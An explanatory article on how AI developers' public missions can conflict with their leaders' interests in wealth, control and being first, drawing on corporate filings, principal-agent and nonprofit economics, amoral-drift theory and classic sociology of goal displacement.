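# Conflicts between an AI developer's stated mission and its leaders' personal ambitions

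## What an AI company's mission is, who runs the company, and what counts as a conflict

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have committed to a public purpose, usually some version of benefiting humanity. Their leaders also stand to gain money, power and reputation from the decisions they make in the name of that purpose. A goal conflict exists when the choice that best serves the stated mission differs from the one that best serves the person making it. Charities and universities have the same problem, but it draws particular attention in AI because developers describe their own technology as potentially very dangerous, and because a handful of people decide how quickly to release it.

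OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a decision of this sort in the late summer of 2026, when it had to choose whether to sell its new model, Astra, or hold it back for some months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on September 1, rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, such a model needs no step-by-step human help to discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems, and to work out how to attack through them. OpenAI had already paused some training and testing as Astra approached the threshold, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the company's legal commitments. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and said that Astra would come out soon. It has since released models under that name.

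A company whose mission is to benefit humanity has reason to hold the model back, so that engineers can test the safeguards and network defenders can close holes. The same mission can also support release, since defenders can use the model too, and a company that falls behind may lose its say in how the technology develops. The company's leader also has to weigh the fact that a delay postpones revenue, may lower the price investors will pay for shares, and gives a rival the chance to launch first. Self-interest can also favour delay, because a disaster would hurt a leader far more than a late launch. But the decision that best serves the mission can easily differ from the one that best serves the leader. It is unknown whether personal considerations influenced OpenAI's leaders over Astra.

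Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that reviews safety, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. As Not For Private Gain points out, the reasons and dates remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether much money was at stake either time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned for such conflicts. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the independent body that helps govern the company. One example it gives of the trust's work is making sure that leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives".

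### The stated missions

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The company defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The mission is legally binding and appears in the certificates of incorporation of both the nonprofit parent and the for-profit company below it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the for-profit cannot amend its statement of the mission without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before approving a change.

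Other versions of the mission have circulated, and they carry different weight. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, OpenAI's tax form for 2022 described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and a form it filed in late 2025 left out both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Critics have emphasized the loss of "safely", but a tax form only describes a charity to the public, and changing it does not amend the certificate. When Delaware's attorney general finished reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, her office still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology", in a statement published in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles in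 April 2026 (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*), but they are a public statement and do not bind anyone the way the certificate does.

Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose is also binding, because the company wrote it into its certificate of incorporation, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering.

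The other three developers have set out their missions only in public statements. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, wrote in a July 2025 public letter that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, meaning AI that surpasses people and works for each user's own goals. Musk's xAI set out to understand the universe. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, still grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a startup that had built a public good into its governance. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and an ordinary Texas corporation. SpaceX's mission, which Fortune (2026) quoted from the prospectus, is about space travel except for one phrase that keeps xAI's old aim, "to understand the true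 nature of the universe".

A mission's wording affects how easily a conflict can arise. Meta aims to put a product in as many hands as possible, which is also how it makes money, so its mission would seldom require it to hold back a profitable model. SpaceX's phrase is about knowledge and doesn't specify who should benefit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind name humanity as the beneficiary, and a model that sells well can be bad for humanity. Yet even those three missions are too broad to settle a question like the one about Astra, so somebody has to interpret them, and that person usually has something to gain.

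### Legal forms, boards and votes

A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it must spend any surplus on its charitable purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its founding certificate ruled out "the private gain of any person". The group Not For Private Gain, which published *An Open Letter*, takes its name from that phrase. If a nonprofit's directors depart from its purpose, a state attorney general objects on behalf of the people the nonprofit is supposed to help, because there are no shareholders to do so. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general identified those people as "all of humanity".

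A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and may pay them profits. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This requirement is loose, because by default the directors have no duty to put the mission above investors. Not For Private Gain raised this objection when OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC. OpenAI's eventual agreement with California went beyond the default in one area, safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

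The board of directors is the small group with legal authority over a company. It hires and fires the chief executive, approves pay and budgets, and makes major decisions such as whether to sell the company. Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the organisation and not for themselves. A nonprofit's directors must also further its charitable mission. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that shareholders elect the board in a typical corporation, the model from which OpenAI and Anthropic departed. Startup investors commonly insist on board seats to reduce their risk.

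A share carries both a claim on the company's money and a vote on who runs it. A company can issue classes of stock that combine these in different proportions. At SpaceX, one class has one vote per share and another has ten. Suppose a founder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares, all with ten votes, and the public holds 80 with one vote each. The founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, with a fifth of the economic stake. If all other shares have one vote, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only slightly more than one eleventh of the stock (about 9%) to hold a majority of the votes. Founder shares of this kind let their holder sell most of a company and keep running it. The Next Web (2026) describes such designs as common among large American technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent).

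| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Status of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | In the certificate |
| Anthropic | PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; for the other seats, the seven founders' joint share has 50.1% of the votes | In the certificate |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the ten-vote shares | Public statement |
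| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, with about 82.4% of the votes | Public statement |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares | Public statement |

Musk's percentage comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where the company calculated what he would hold once its public offering closed.

### What leaders may want for themselves

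Personal ambition covers at least four different wants, and a leader can have one without the others.

Wealth is the easiest to see. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion for the company. The sale also gave existing shareholders a market price for their stock, which moves with each product launch or delay. The sums could become much larger. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that a company that succeeded in building AGI could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

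Leaders can want control apart from money. Anthropic's founder share separates the two, since it carries a majority of the general votes but no claim on profits. Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for what a person gains from being in charge beyond any return that other owners share. But a founder may seek control to protect the company's mission as well as their own position, and the same share structure can serve either purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have argued that market pressure tends to erode a public company's social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes the remedies they suggest to a founder who wants to resist that pressure, which include stock with unequal votes.

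Standing means reputation among colleagues, governments and perhaps historians. Filings reveal little about this ambition, and it can work for or against the mission, because some people want to be known for caution. The ambition to build the technology first is narrower, and OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of how it means to pursue its mission, contains what amounts to a test of it. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Someone who only wants humanity to have safe AGI could keep that promise without losing anything, but someone who wants to be the one to build it would have to give up that goal. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the promise still held and to describe what it had done to prepare for keeping it.

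A leader with such a conflict may still be sincere, believing that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does and that rivals would handle it worse. For that person, the mission requires staying in charge and building it first, and the money pays for the computers. The belief may be correct, but it is also very convenient for the leader. Because ambition and conviction would lead to the same action, nobody can tell from the action which of them produced it. Sometimes a company deliberately ties a leader's personal gain to its mission. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's pay package at SpaceX depends partly on the share price and partly on the establishment of a colony on Mars, so he earns more if the company achieves one of its stated aims. A goal conflict therefore has to be identified by asking what each choice would do for the mission and for the person choosing, rather than by guessing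 at that person's character.

### Conflicts of interest, and disputes that resemble goal conflicts

Company law mostly uses a narrower definition, in which a conflict of interest arises when a decision-maker has a personal stake in a particular transaction or decision, such as a director voting on a contract with a firm that the director owns. The usual remedies are to disclose the stake, leave the room, or hand the decision to people without one. OpenAI's agreement with California, for example, requires most directors to be independent, with "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", but the company's own board decides who meets that standard. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined in the past year, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, and argues that this may create conflicts of interest. Any such conflict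 would concern OpenAI's dealings with those companies and would imply nothing about either man's commitment to the mission. The law has more difficulty with a chief executive who badly wants to be first but has no shares or outside business, and so may have nothing to disclose.

People also use "conflict with the mission" for disputes that have little to do with anyone's ambition, most commonly those between mission and profit. Any chief executive, however selfless, faces this conflict at a company that owes its investors a return. A leader's interests can conflict with the mission even where there is no profit, as when the head of a charity blocks a merger that would help its beneficiaries but abolish the head's job. They can also conflict with the interests of shareholders, who might prefer a different boss. A useful test is whether someone equally informed, with nothing personal to gain,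 would make the same decision. If not, the leader's interests are part of the problem; otherwise, the problem comes from the company's finances or the difficulty of the decision itself.

People who care equally about a mission can disagree about what it requires. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter telling the directors that they had "undermined our mission and company", and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Fan and Nguyen cite one source who attributed the rupture to a division between supporters of commercialisation and supporters of the nonprofit mission, but the staff, like the board, claimed to be defending the mission. Neither claim settles the matter, because many employees also held stakes in OpenAI's future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*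 treats such people as "superstakeholders", whose pay gives them the same reason as investors to want growth. An employee could have signed the letter out of a considered view about safety, loyalty to a colleague and concern for the value of their shares, and might not have been able to say how much each mattered.

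## Why a leader's interests can pull away from the mission

Economists treat goal conflicts as a principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it and makes decisions along the way. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, set out a version that is still standard. If both people look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on watching and restricting the agent, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, for example by paying for an outside audit. Some loss usually remains, because perfect supervision would cost more than it saved. Jensen and Meckling called the total of this spending and the remaining loss "agency costs".

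Jensen and Meckling mostly had in mind a founder who sells part of a company and goes on running it. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the company's money on a needlessly grand office loses the whole dollar, while a manager who owns 2% of the shares loses only two cents. Luxuries therefore get cheaper for the manager as the stake shrinks. Their examples include "a larger than optimal computer to play with". They thought lost effort probably mattered more than luxuries, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to take on the trouble of a new venture.

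Investors can anticipate that a founder who sells shares will then spend partly at their expense, so they pay less for the shares. Suppose a founder's company is worth $100 million, but buyers expect this spending to reduce its value to $90 million after the sale. They will pay $9 million for a tenth of it. The founder's remaining 90% is worth $81 million, so the founder ends up with $90 million and bears the whole $10 million loss. That gives the founder a reason to accept supervision before selling. A stated mission to benefit humanity has no such protection, because humanity doesn't buy shares and so can't demand a discount for the neglect it expects.

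Humanity also cannot hire a chief executive, read the accounts or fire anyone, so somebody with interests of their own has to do these things on its behalf. The law gives these representatives little help. A state attorney general can act for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, but according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the people affected by a public benefit corporation have no right to sue over its mission. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce its trust. According to the chapter, such stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it pursue something unsafe and profitable.

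A chief executive at one of these companies works for shareholders as well as for the mission, and the usual way of aligning the executive with shareholders can worsen the conflict with the mission. An executive who owns 2% of the company loses two cents of every dollar that caution costs it. Shareholders worry that such an executive may be too careless with their money, so they tie more of the executive's pay to the share price. Because this also increases what the executive loses by being cautious, the smaller stake may have been better for the mission.

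### Why paying for results can reduce safety

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

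In the simplest form of their model, pay follows a straight line:

*pay = α × measured result + β*

Here β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured result. The result depends on effort and partly on luck. The agent keeps adding effort to a task until the bonus for a little more no longer covers the personal cost of providing it. Time and attention are limited, so more effort on one task usually makes effort on the other more costly. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the best bonus for the principal when the first task is measurable and the second is not:

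*α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]*

B₁ is the value to the principal of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of slightly more effort on the unmeasured one. The Cs describe how the agent's personal cost rises with effort, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator's only effect is to shrink the bonus when luck has a large influence (σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (r). So the important part is the numerator, which is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces.

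An AI company can measure revenue and scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) much more easily than it can measure how safe a model is, especially in untested situations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra unit of commercial effort is worth 1 to the mission, an extra unit of safety effort is worth 3, and each unit of commercial effort displaces half a unit of safety effort. The first part of the formula is then 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, so a bonus for commercial results would do more harm than good, however accurately the company measured them. If commercial effort displaced only a tenth of a unit of safety effort, the figure would be 0.7 and some bonus would make sense. If commercial work makes safety work easier, as it might when engineers improve reliability for paying customers, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher than it would be for commercial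 work alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a starker result for a case in which the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the agent can move effort freely between tasks. The principal should then pay a fixed salary and no bonus, because any bonus, however small, would draw all the agent's effort to the measured task. The result assumes that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will do some work without extra pay. On a fixed salary, the agent doesn't mind how that work is divided between tasks and is willing to follow the principal's wishes.

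Few real jobs are that extreme, and a fixed salary would not be enough at an AI company if its chief executive already holds a lot of stock. The stock acts as a large bonus for anything that raises the company's value, whatever the employment contract provides. It rewards some safety work, since an accident that drove customers away would lower the stock price, but it does not reward preventing harm to outsiders that would never cost the company anything.

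Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose splitting the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company can keep its safety staff off sales targets, but the chief executive still divides money and computers between the safety and sales teams, and so is responsible for both. Another remedy is to restrict what the agent may do, which they regard as a substitute for incentives where performance is hard to assess. A rule against releasing a model before certain tests are complete doesn't depend on measuring how much the leader cares about safety.

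*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers tying pay to safety through stock grants that would deliver more shares if a company met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. Such grants typically run for three years, but some dangers may not appear for decades, and recruits would not want to wait that long to be paid. Whoever chose and calculated the safety measure would also have great influence over everyone's income. The chapter therefore suggests giving this job to an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust, rather than to a board that might itself drift from the mission. Even with an outside referee, paying for a safety score can draw effort away from the dangers the score leaves out, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom identified.

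### Nonprofit status as a way to weaken the profit motive

An organisation can also make profit less attractive to its leader, instead of paying the leader for the right things. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why anyone would start a firm whose profits they can never take home. In their model, customers pay first and the entrepreneur chooses the quality afterwards. A contract can't enforce good quality because a court cannot tell whether the quality was good enough. Lowering quality saves money, but it either harms the entrepreneur's reputation or troubles them because they care about the customers. The owner of a for-profit firm can keep the savings as cash, while the head of a nonprofit can enjoy them only as perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less than cash.

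Suppose, again with invented figures, that cutting corners would save $10 million and that the damage to reputation and conscience feels like losing $6 million. The for-profit owner cuts corners because doing so leaves a net gain of $4 million. If a dollar of perquisites is worth only 50 cents to the head of the nonprofit, the same savings are worth $5 million, which is less than $6 million, so the nonprofit maintains its quality. Customers who understand this will pay the nonprofit more. Glaeser and Shleifer showed that a completely selfish entrepreneur may therefore choose nonprofit status if the higher price makes up for taking the profits in a less useful form. Staff and donors get similar protection, and donors may need it most, since they cannot take their money back or switch to another supplier.

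Glaeser and Shleifer cite some evidence that fits the model, including the economist Burton Weisbrod's finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones, apparently as a cheap way to keep patients calm. They also acknowledge that in several comparisons of hospitals, researchers had trouble finding any difference in quality. They explain this by suggesting that whatever a court cannot verify may also be hard for a researcher to measure. That is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test.

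Glaeser and Shleifer's model gives two reasons to doubt that nonprofit status could last at a leading AI company. As potential profits rise, taking them as perquisites instead of cash becomes a bigger sacrifice, and they conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Nonprofit status is also a weak commitment if the founder can later convert the firm and pocket the money. When they wrote, American law restricted what a converted firm could do with its profits, and they considered the promise "pretty credible" despite some abuses.

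The model also implies that nonprofit status may do little to restrain a leader whose ambition is to build the technology first. Nonprofit status softens the profit motive only because perquisites are worth less than cash. A nonprofit AI laboratory can spend its surplus on faster computers and more researchers, which may be worth nearly as much as cash to someone who would rather build AGI than be rich. If each dollar of surplus is worth 90 cents to such a leader, the $10 million saved by cutting corners is worth $9 million, and the leader cuts them just as the for-profit owner would.

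### Amoral drift

The leader's desire to stay in charge plays a larger part in the theory of amoral drift, which Hart and Zingales proposed in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They reject the view that companies should pursue only profit, partly because it is often cheaper to avoid damage than to repair it. Many shareholders would accept lower returns to avoid serious harm. Yet Hart and Zingales expect public companies to abandon their social commitments over time, even when most shareholders want to keep them.

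Shareholders feel responsible only for outcomes they can affect. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company at a premium and plans to raise profits by abandoning its safety rules. A small shareholder would gain $1,000 from the sale and would willingly give up $5,000 to preserve the rules, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. Refusing the offer therefore means giving up $1,000 for an expected benefit worth half a cent, and if everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds. A board that wants to keep its position foresees this and abandons the rules before anyone makes a bid. Directors may do the same without any threat of a takeover, because many believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value. The company can therefore lose its safety rules even if nobody involved is greedy and its managers care only about keeping their jobs.

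*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic as they were in early 2025, when neither was publicly traded or realistically at risk of a hostile takeover. The chapter argues that both had guarded against shareholders but remained exposed to superstakeholders, a hard-to-replace group that includes staff and suppliers with a share of future profits. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion of a year earlier. Microsoft had a financial stake in OpenAI and supplied the servers it depended on. Employees who earn only a salary tend to want a stable employer, but those with a lot of stock have more to gain from a risky strategy with a very large potential payoff.

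Startups pay staff in stock because they have little cash, so they cannot simply stop doing so. The chapter discusses two kinds of financing that could provide the cash to pay them instead. One is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. The other is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the existing owners. But AI development costs so much that it is difficult to find enough lenders who care about the mission.

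Whether the drift is inevitable remains unclear. The chapter describes its account of events at OpenAI as speculation, and the original takeover argument does not fit every company. For example, someone who bought every share held by Anthropic's investors still could not choose most of its directors, because its trust elects them. Shareholders also do not always push for profit. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) noted a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social questions, sometimes in favour of actions that could lower a company's market value. In December 2023, Board Agenda reported that Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor of corporate governance, thought a watertight solution might be possible but that "no corporate planner has come up with one".

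### Founders who choose between wealth and control

Most of these theories treat a leader's self-interest as a single thing, although leaders can face a choice between money and control. In *The founder's dilemma*, the business professor Noam Wasserman (2008) argued that the two aims are largely incompatible for founders. Those who give up more of their stock to attract partners, staff and investors build more valuable companies, but a professional manager usually replaces them. Wasserman called this a choice between being "rich" and being "king". *Do You Want To Be Rich* (2016), which introduces a talk by Wasserman, reports that almost half of founding chief executives had lost the post within four years, and that three quarters of those departures were firings.

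Lew Cirne's career shows both choices. He founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats in exchange for funding. The board then decided that the company needed a chief executive with stronger business skills. Cirne's replacement sold it for $375 million in 2006, which Cirne admits he could not have done himself. At his next company, New Relic, Cirne kept both the top job and control of the board, "even at the expense of growing more value" (Wasserman, 2017, *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*).

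That later paper tested the idea on 6,130 American technology and life sciences startups that answered annual surveys between 2005 and 2012. Wasserman scored each company from 0 to 2, giving one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. The main measure of value was the price per share in the latest funding round, multiplied by the number of shares that existed before it. Nearly half of the companies answered more than once, so Wasserman could compare a company with itself over time and rule out the influence of traits that didn't change.

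Each additional point of control went with a valuation 14.6% lower in comparisons within the same company and 18.0% lower across all the responses. Wasserman gives the differences as 17.1% and 22.0%, but his underlying estimates imply that those figures are how much more a company with one point less control was worth. The relationship was particularly strong among startups at least three years old. Wasserman had also expected it to be stronger in industries that need a lot of capital, which would have been important for AI, but he found no reliable difference.

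The study doesn't prove that control lowers value. Some founders may stay in control because no good investor wanted to join them, and comparing each company with itself over time can't rule this out if the company's prospects changed between surveys. Wasserman doesn't assume in his tests which causes which. The companies were also tiny compared with AI developers, with a median of 26 employees and $7 million raised. A few founders get both wealth and control. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, for instance, have kept most of the votes in very valuable companies.

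The finding is ambiguous for a company with a public mission, because valuation measures what investors will pay, and a mission may require a company to give some of that up. A founder who refuses to share control may be protecting the mission or only a job, and the survey results don't show which. Giving up control also has dangers. strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* repeats Wasserman's warning that venture capitalists can add pressure to "swing for the fences", or take big risks for a big win. The research does support the claim that some people will give up a great deal of money to remain in charge, which matters in the example below.

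### What a delay would cost three leaders

In this invented example, an AI company worth $500 billion must decide whether to delay a new model while engineers test it further. The delay would lower the company's value by 4%, or $20 billion. The company could have any one of three leaders. Leader A owns 2% of the company. Leader B also owns 2% but has pledged 80% of that stake to charity. Leader C owns nothing but values the job at $1 billion, and the delay would anger investors, raising C's chance of being fired from 5% to 20%.

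| Leader | How the loss arises | Personal loss from delay |
|---|---|---|
| A, owns 2% | 2% of $20 billion | $400 million |
| B, owns 2% and has pledged 80% of it | The 20% of the $400 million that B would have kept | $80 million |
| C, owns nothing but fears dismissal | An extra 15% chance of losing something worth $1 billion | $150 million |

Each leader will choose the delay only if they value the mission's gain from it more than their own loss. That gain must be worth more than $400 million to A, more than $80 million to B and more than $150 million to C.

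Suppose the delay is worth $30 billion to everyone else combined, even after subtracting what the other shareholders lose. Someone with nothing at stake would delay. If all three leaders value each dollar of benefit to other people at one cent of their own money, they value the gain at $300 million. B and C then delay, and A releases the model. All three care equally about humanity and differ only in their circumstances. If A valued each dollar of benefit to other people at two cents, A would delay too.

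The pledge greatly reduces B's financial motive but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. B's charity would still lose $320 million from a delay. If B cares half as much about the charity's money as about personal money, that loss adds $160 million to the cost of delay, and B must value the mission's gain at more than $240 million to favor delay.

C's position shows that someone without shares can have a bigger personal stake than someone with billions of dollars' worth. Whether C stands to lose by delaying the model or by releasing it depends on who can dismiss C. If a board devoted to the mission would raise the chance of dismissal by the same amount for releasing the model too early, C would stand to lose $150 million by releasing it, though such a board might not be able to enforce the dismissal. A founder with a majority of the votes needn't fear dismissal for either choice, and is free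 to protect the mission or ignore it. Someone with both A's shares and C's risk of dismissal would lose $550 million from the delay.

The calculations unrealistically treat every dollar as equally important to its owner. A person with $10 billion might hardly notice losing $400 million, and might care far more about being the first to build AGI. Adding that ambition to the table would require guessing its value.

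### When interests and mission coincide

Sometimes the leader loses nothing by putting the mission first. A company's need to protect its reputation can have this effect. Glaeser and Shleifer list reputation, along with certification and competition, among the substitutes for nonprofit status. Suppose that releasing the untested model carried a 10% chance of a scandal that would halve the company's value. The expected loss would be $25 billion, more than the $20 billion cost of waiting, so A would be $100 million better off with the delay. Reputation has this effect only if people would discover the fault and trace it to the company. Competition helps when customers can judge quality and move elsewhere, but if they mainly want the newest model, the company that waits loses customers.

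Customers may also pay for safety directly. According to Board Agenda, Tallarita considered this the best hope for private governance of AI safety, if such governance is possible at all, and proposed to "strike an alliance with the profit motive". A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop another customer from using the model to attack a hospital. Companies are therefore likely to do more to protect their customers than to protect everyone else, unless the law makes them pay for harm to outsiders. Tallarita concluded that corporate governance could not replace government in the long term where the risks are catastrophic.

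Leaders would also suffer in a large enough catastrophe, which gives even a selfish one some reason for care, but a large financial gain can outweigh that reason. Suppose that A, a leader who would gain $400 million by releasing a model, values personal survival at $10 billion. A would give up the $400 million to avoid a 4% chance of death, but would give up no more than $100 million to avoid a 1% chance. On selfish grounds alone, A would therefore release a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth, or roughly 80 million expected deaths. If A also believes that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, giving up the $400 million to wait would make A hardly any safer.

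## How organisations change their goals without renouncing them

The leaders in the example above face one decision and know roughly what they stand to lose. More often, a mission changes through a long series of decisions, each reasonable enough at the time, and nobody proposes giving it up. Sociologists call this goal displacement. They worked out much of the theory before 1960 by studying a political party, government offices, a dam-building agency and a charity.

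### Four classic cases

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and disillusioned socialist, explained in *Political Parties* (1911) how leaders come to protect their own position. His main case was Germany's Social Democratic Party, because a party committed to equality should be the least likely to develop a ruling clique. A mass membership can't settle every question at a meeting, so the party hires officials. The officials learn the procedures, control the party's newspapers and money, and become hard to replace, while most members are glad to leave the work to them. Many of the officials had been manual workers and would have found it very hard to go back. They therefore avoided anything that might lead the government to break up the party, including the radical action it existed to organise. Michels thought every large organisation would come to be ruled by a few leaders, and called this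 tendency the "iron law of oligarchy".

Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a few leaders come to control any organisation, does not always hold. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union whose members regularly voted one organised party out of office and the other in. They attributed this partly to printers' good pay and social standing, which meant a defeated leader could return to the trade without losing much. By the same reasoning, leaders should be more likely to cling to power when they have nothing comparable to go back to, and few jobs compare with running a company that builds the most advanced AI.

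In Robert Merton's version, an organisation's goals can change without a self-interested leader. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that an office needs predictable staff, so it trains people to follow rules and promotes those who do. They come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where this defeats the purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous US residence they required.

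A technical lead could become an end in itself in the same way. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AI's effects on society, which makes the lead a means to the mission. But a company that hires and promotes people for keeping it ahead may gradually fill with people who see being ahead as the goal.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how outside pressure changed the goals of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and develop a poor region. The agency needed local allies, so it handed its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby for better-off farmers. This helped to protect the electricity programme. In return, the agency took on its allies' aims. It sided against other federal agencies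 that were trying to help poor farmers, and abandoned a policy of keeping wide strips of reservoir shore in public ownership. Selznick used the term co-optation for bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to avert a threat to it. AI developers that depend on a few investors and suppliers of computing power could take on their aims in the same way, although a supplier may want only payment.

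David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) describes the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. The charity paid for much of the work behind the vaccine that trials proved effective in 1955. After this success it still had a national network of enthusiastic volunteers, and Sills expected it to find another cause. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis. The change is hard to object to, since the network was useful and the need was real, but the charity wanted to continue before it had a new reason to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and there is no equally clear point at which the company could declare that achieved and close.

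### Evidence from lenders and hospitals

Case studies explain how drift happens but can't show how common it is, because researchers tend to choose organisations that changed. Economists have tried to measure drift in microfinance, the business of making very small loans to poor people, where many lenders began as charities and later sought profits. They usually track average loan size, assuming that poorer customers borrow less.

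Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch (2007) examined 124 lenders in 49 countries and found that a lender could make a profit while serving poor people, but faced a trade-off between profit and serving the very poorest. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010) followed 379 lenders over 11 years and found no general drift towards larger loans or city customers. Loans tended to grow where profit per customer rose, but also where costs rose, so an efficient lender could keep making small loans. Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift, since a customer who borrows more each year may be getting less poor.

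Hospitals offer a sharper test because some change legal form on a known date. Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002) studied American hospitals that became for-profit. In the first year or two after the change, profits rose markedly, staffing fell and more patients died. After that, the decline in quality was much smaller. They found no similar decline when hospitals stopped being for-profit. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) got more reassuring results when they compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that didn't. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others, but they detected no difference between the two groups in how death rates changed among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. The converted hospitals didn't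 start taking fewer poor patients either.

So a change of legal form seems to reliably improve an organisation's finances, while its effect on the mission varies. But regulators and insurers were watching these hospitals, and deaths are easy to count. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI developer is benefiting humanity, so drift from that mission is easier to miss and also easier to allege.

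### How sincere people come to believe what suits them

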